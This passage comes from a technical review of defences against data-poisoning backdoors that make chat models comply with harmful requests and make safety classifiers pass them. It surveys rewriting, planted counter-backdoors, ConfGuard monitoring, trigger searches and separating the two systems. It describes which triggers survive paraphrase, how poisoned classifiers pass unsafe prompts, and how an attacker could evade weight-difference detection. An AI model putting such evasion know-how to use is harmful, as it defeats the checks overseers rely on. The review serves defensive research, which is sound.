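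A success rate of 30.7% is still high, but the test used far more poison than an attacker seems to need. If rewriting disarmed 90% of the poisoned examples, 40 of the 400 would remain, which is enough for a compliance backdoor according to Souly and colleagues. Only about three of the 32 that Bowers and colleagues used would remain. The method might therefore work better against small doses, but another of Halloran and Bhatt's results is a reason for caution. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples, of which 2% were harmful and contained no trigger. The model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before this training and 72.0% afterwards. With rewriting, it still complied with 33.4%.

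Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that the trusted examples help. Their argument treats the rewriter as holding a hidden judgement about whether a text is benign or malicious, and uses Bayes' theorem:

odds of "benign" with trusted examples = odds without them × P(examples | benign) / P(examples | malicious)

The proof assumes that the last ratio is greater than 1 because the examples come from a benign collection. It therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular trigger will disappear.

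Rewriting would probably not remove a trigger that is part of a text's subject or format. Wu and colleagues had three language models paraphrase poisoned benchmark questions and then filtered the results. A trigger based on the question's topic survived in at least 99.58% of the examples, and one based on the punctuation of the answer options survived in all of them. Wu and colleagues did not test Halloran and Bhatt's rewriter, but an instruction to remove harm does not call for changing a harmless topic. The rewriter would also have little to remove from poison made entirely of harmless questions and answers, like that of Kong and colleagues. And since the rewriter is itself a language model, it could carry a backdoor that makes it leave triggered examples unchanged.

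If this method were applied to a classifier's data, it could teach the classifier to flag harmless text, as in *Rapid Poison*, because the rewriter might make a request harmless but leave its "harmful" label in place. A developer could instead ask the rewriter for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. This would probably break up a random trigger string, leaving a few harmful requests labelled harmless but with no shared trigger. A few dozen ordinary labelling errors among thousands of examples should do little damage, but nobody appears to have tested this on a poisoned classifier.

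### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a defence that allows poisoned data into training and then tries to remove its effect. The developer adds four backdoors of their own to the fine-tuning data, each linking a rare token to a fixed string of random words. These make up 4% of the data. After the model has trained on this data, including anything the attacker planted, the developer adds the four known triggers to 128 clean examples and trains the model to answer them normally instead of producing the random words. If the model stores all its backdoors in a partly shared form, removing the known ones should also remove the attacker's.

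Kim and Lee provide some evidence for this shared form. They identified the two main directions in which the attacker's trigger changed the activations, and did the same for the developer's triggers. On average, 25% to 37% of the change caused by one side's triggers lay along the other side's main directions, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions.

In the main tests, the attacker poisoned 20% of 52,000 examples to make the model either rude or unwilling to answer. For Llama2-7B, four attacks designed to produce rude answers succeeded 84% to 96% of the time without the defence and at most 0.9% of the time with it. Further training on the 128 clean examples alone left three of the four attacks succeeding more than 80% of the time. The defence also reduced accuracy. After the same attacks and the defence, Qwen3-8B followed 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with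 90% for a version that never trained on poison.

The defence depends on planting the right number of backdoors. In a smaller Qwen model, an attack based on sentence structure still worked 99% of the time after one backdoor was planted. Planting two or four reduced the success rate of every attack to below 2%, but with six, the rates were between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many planted triggers teach the model to respond strangely to anything unusual in its input. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't check directly whether four is also the right number for their own model.

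The method might miss a backdoor that the model acquired in pretraining, because the model would not learn it at the same time as the developer's backdoor. Kim and Lee didn't test this, or compliance with harmful requests, a few dozen poisoned examples, or several attackers at once. A developer could presumably use the same method on a classifier, with a meaningless label in place of the random words. But they would have to treat the chat model and the classifier separately, and success with one would not show that the other was clean.

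### Detecting a memorised answer

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors the finished model's output instead. A model that has memorised an attacker's sentence writes each token with near certainty, whereas an ordinary answer usually has points where several words would fit. ConfGuard flags an answer if more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. It needs no second model and added only 0.4% to response time.

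With 10% of the training data poisoned, ConfGuard caught an average of 97% to 99% of triggered answers from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset. It wrongly flagged an average of 2% to 8% of ordinary answers. In the worst combination of model, dataset and attack, it flagged 60% of them. Even 2% would be a lot for a busy chat service, and Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to flag only 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

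In every test, the attacker wanted the model to produce one fixed piece of text. Wang and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a model that goes through 10,000 training examples three times. If 10% of the examples share the attacker's sentence, the model trains on that sentence 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. A compliance backdoor teaches the model a different answer to each harmful request, so there may be no memorised sentence to detect. ConfGuard might do better against Hu and colleagues' agent, which issues one fixed command.

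ConfGuard can't protect a classifier that returns a one-word verdict, since there is no long run of tokens to examine and near certainty is normal in a good classifier. But unlike a learned safety classifier, it has two fixed thresholds and no training data, so poisoned text can't give it a backdoor.

### Searching finished models for the trigger

Developers can apply some detection methods to both systems. Hughes and colleagues included chat models and safety classifiers among the roughly 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen*. They assumed a defender who knows what misbehaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but not the training data or a clean copy of the model.

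The simplest way to search for a trigger is to add one candidate token at a time to about 150 test prompts, then rank the candidates by how often they cause the misbehaviour. When researchers tried this with about 24,000 tokens, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. These results overstate what an auditor could achieve, because the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. The search is also practical only for very short triggers. Trying every single token takes 3.6 million tests per model, while trying every pair from the same list would take about 86 billion.

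In three of the six safety classifiers, the planted trigger made 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts pass, with no comparable effect in the matching clean models. In a fourth, built on Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked first, but this did not help identify it because 97% of the random tokens also changed the verdict. A developer should still reject a classifier that almost any added token can defeat, even without finding the trigger.

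Searches that used the model's gradients to construct an input never recovered the planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead. To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues measured

coupling = size of ∂²*B* / ∂*θ* ∂*x*

where *B* is the strength of the model's internal signal for refusal, *θ* its weights and *x* the input. The coupling shows how much a change in the input alters the weights' influence on refusal. It falls sharply if a trigger leads the model to bypass the weights that normally carry out refusal, and usually falls less for an ordinary jailbreak. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a search using this measure found the planted trigger 42% of the time. That is useful to an investigator, but a failed search would say little about whether a model was safe.

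Khilar developed a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. It then compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base. On two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

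An attacker could defeat this method without weakening the backdoor by adding the method's score to the training loss as a penalty. But that requires control of the training procedure, which a data poisoning attacker doesn't have. The method also assumes a trustworthy base model, which is a more serious limitation for joint compromise. If the base model already contained the backdoor, subtracting its weights would remove much of the evidence, so the method could easily miss a backdoor that the chat model and classifier both inherited.

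Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, doesn't need clean weights for comparison. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it tries to make a model reproduce memorised poison, then looks for recurring strings. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with an insecure-code backdoor. It is less promising for triggers based on a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's premise on a topic-triggered backdoor by generating 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the topic, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

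### What each kind of separation closes

These defences don't remove the connections between the model and its classifier. A developer could remove each connection by making a different choice for the classifier. The table is an inference from how the systems work, because the poisoning experiments did not directly compare shared and separate sources.

| Choice for the classifier | Route it closes | What could still carry poison to both | Main cost |
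|---|---|---|---|
| A different base model | Shared weights | Web pages in both pretraining sets, or a shared fine-tuning dataset | Training or licensing another model, possibly a weaker one |
| A different labelled dataset | Shared rows | Shared weights, or one model that wrote both datasets | Collecting harmful examples twice, or training on fewer |
| A different labeller and text generator | Data written or screened by one compromised model | Shared weights, or poisoned text that an honest labeller marks correctly | Checking or rewriting every example |
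| A separate classifier in place of a probe | The chat model's activations | Shared weights, datasets or labellers | Much more computing power |
| A different team | None by itself, though it limits what one insider can change | Any files or models that both teams use | Duplicated work and slower updates |

Some of the work needed to separate the two systems is easy to estimate. If a person needs a minute to label an example, Bowers and colleagues' 33,000 examples would take 550 hours. The 1.19 million examples behind the generative Qwen3Guard models would take nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Replacing a probe with a separate classifier would probably use more computing power and reduce accuracy, because Cunningham and colleagues got their best results from using both. Separate teams or datasets could also slow the response to new jailbreaks.

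The classifiers described earlier from Anthropic, Meta, the Qwen Team and OpenAI all start from their developers' own models. Sharma and colleagues do not say whether their first classifier shared preference data with the chat model.

Changing only the base model might even make things worse if the two systems still share a poisoned dataset. The table gives results from Hughes and colleagues for the most effective trigger in each case.

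| Base model | Triggered harmful requests the chat model answers | Triggered harmful requests the classifier passes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 100% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 96% |

Llama-3.1-8B learned to comply more readily than any other model but mostly resisted learning to mislabel. If a developer built both systems on it, about 12% of triggered requests would get through (0.82 × 0.15), assuming independent failures. Moving the classifier to Llama-3.2-1B would raise that to 82%. These estimates are only illustrative because the researchers trained each behaviour separately and the most effective trigger may differ between figures. A developer couldn't know which base model would resist an unknown attack.

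Using separate sources throughout also gives poison more ways to enter. If each source has a 1% chance of being poisoned, as in the worked example, two independent sources compromise at least one system about 2% of the time, twice as often as a single shared source, but they rarely compromise both. Separation is therefore worthwhile if the attacker needs to compromise both systems. With the example's compliance and miss rates, and assuming that any two backdoors share a trigger, it lowers the average share of triggered requests that get through from 1.1% to 0.35%.

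Separating the two systems achieves much less if the attacker already has a reliable jailbreak for the chat model. The attacker then needs to poison only the classifier, and the classifier's separate data source is just as likely to contain poison as the shared one was.

Good records of where data came from would make separation easier to check. Two datasets with different names may contain the same public examples or text from the same model, and a developer can find this out only if the records trace the data back to its original sources. Developers can use cryptographic hashes, short codes that change when a file changes, to check that nobody has altered a dataset since a given date, but not whether it was already poisoned by then.

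### Whether separate systems fail separately

The calculation above assumes that a sound chat model and a sound classifier fail independently, but measurements of language models on other tasks suggest they often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on large sets of benchmark results and found that when both were wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was generally higher between more accurate models and between models that shared characteristics. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that such similarity is a problem when one model supervises another.

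In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

These agreement rates can't be applied directly to safety classifiers. A harmful request has only one wrong verdict, "safe", so any two classifiers that miss it must agree. The relevant measure is how often two systems fail on the same requests. The Colombian test offers a rough guide, since all 15 models failed together on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 60. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed together on about one question in 33,000.

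The effect of correlation on two layers of protection follows from a standard formula. If the model fails with probability *p*, the classifier fails with probability *q*, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, then

probability that both fail = *pq* + *ρ* √( *p*(1 − *p*) *q*(1 − *q*) )

With *p* and *q* at 5%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the combined failure rate from the worked example's 0.25% to about 2.6%. Even without poison, ordinary shared weaknesses could therefore make the combined system fail about ten times as often as it would if the failures were independent. The 0.5 is only an example, because these benchmarks measured knowledge and not the ability to recognise or refuse harmful requests.

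Buying a classifier from another company may not prevent the same poisoned data from compromising both the classifier and the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any direct relationship between the two models. Shared training data is one possible explanation.

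Measuring the correlation between two models' mistakes shows a developer how much a second layer helps against ordinary failures, but not whether the models share a backdoor. Shared mistakes come from inputs that both models find difficult, so ordinary tests can reveal them, whereas checking for a shared backdoor requires the trigger. Two models could make nearly identical mistakes without either being poisoned, or quite different mistakes despite having learned the same backdoor from the same web pages. An auditor who recovers a trigger from the chat model should therefore try it on the classifier too, even if the two systems have no known source in common.
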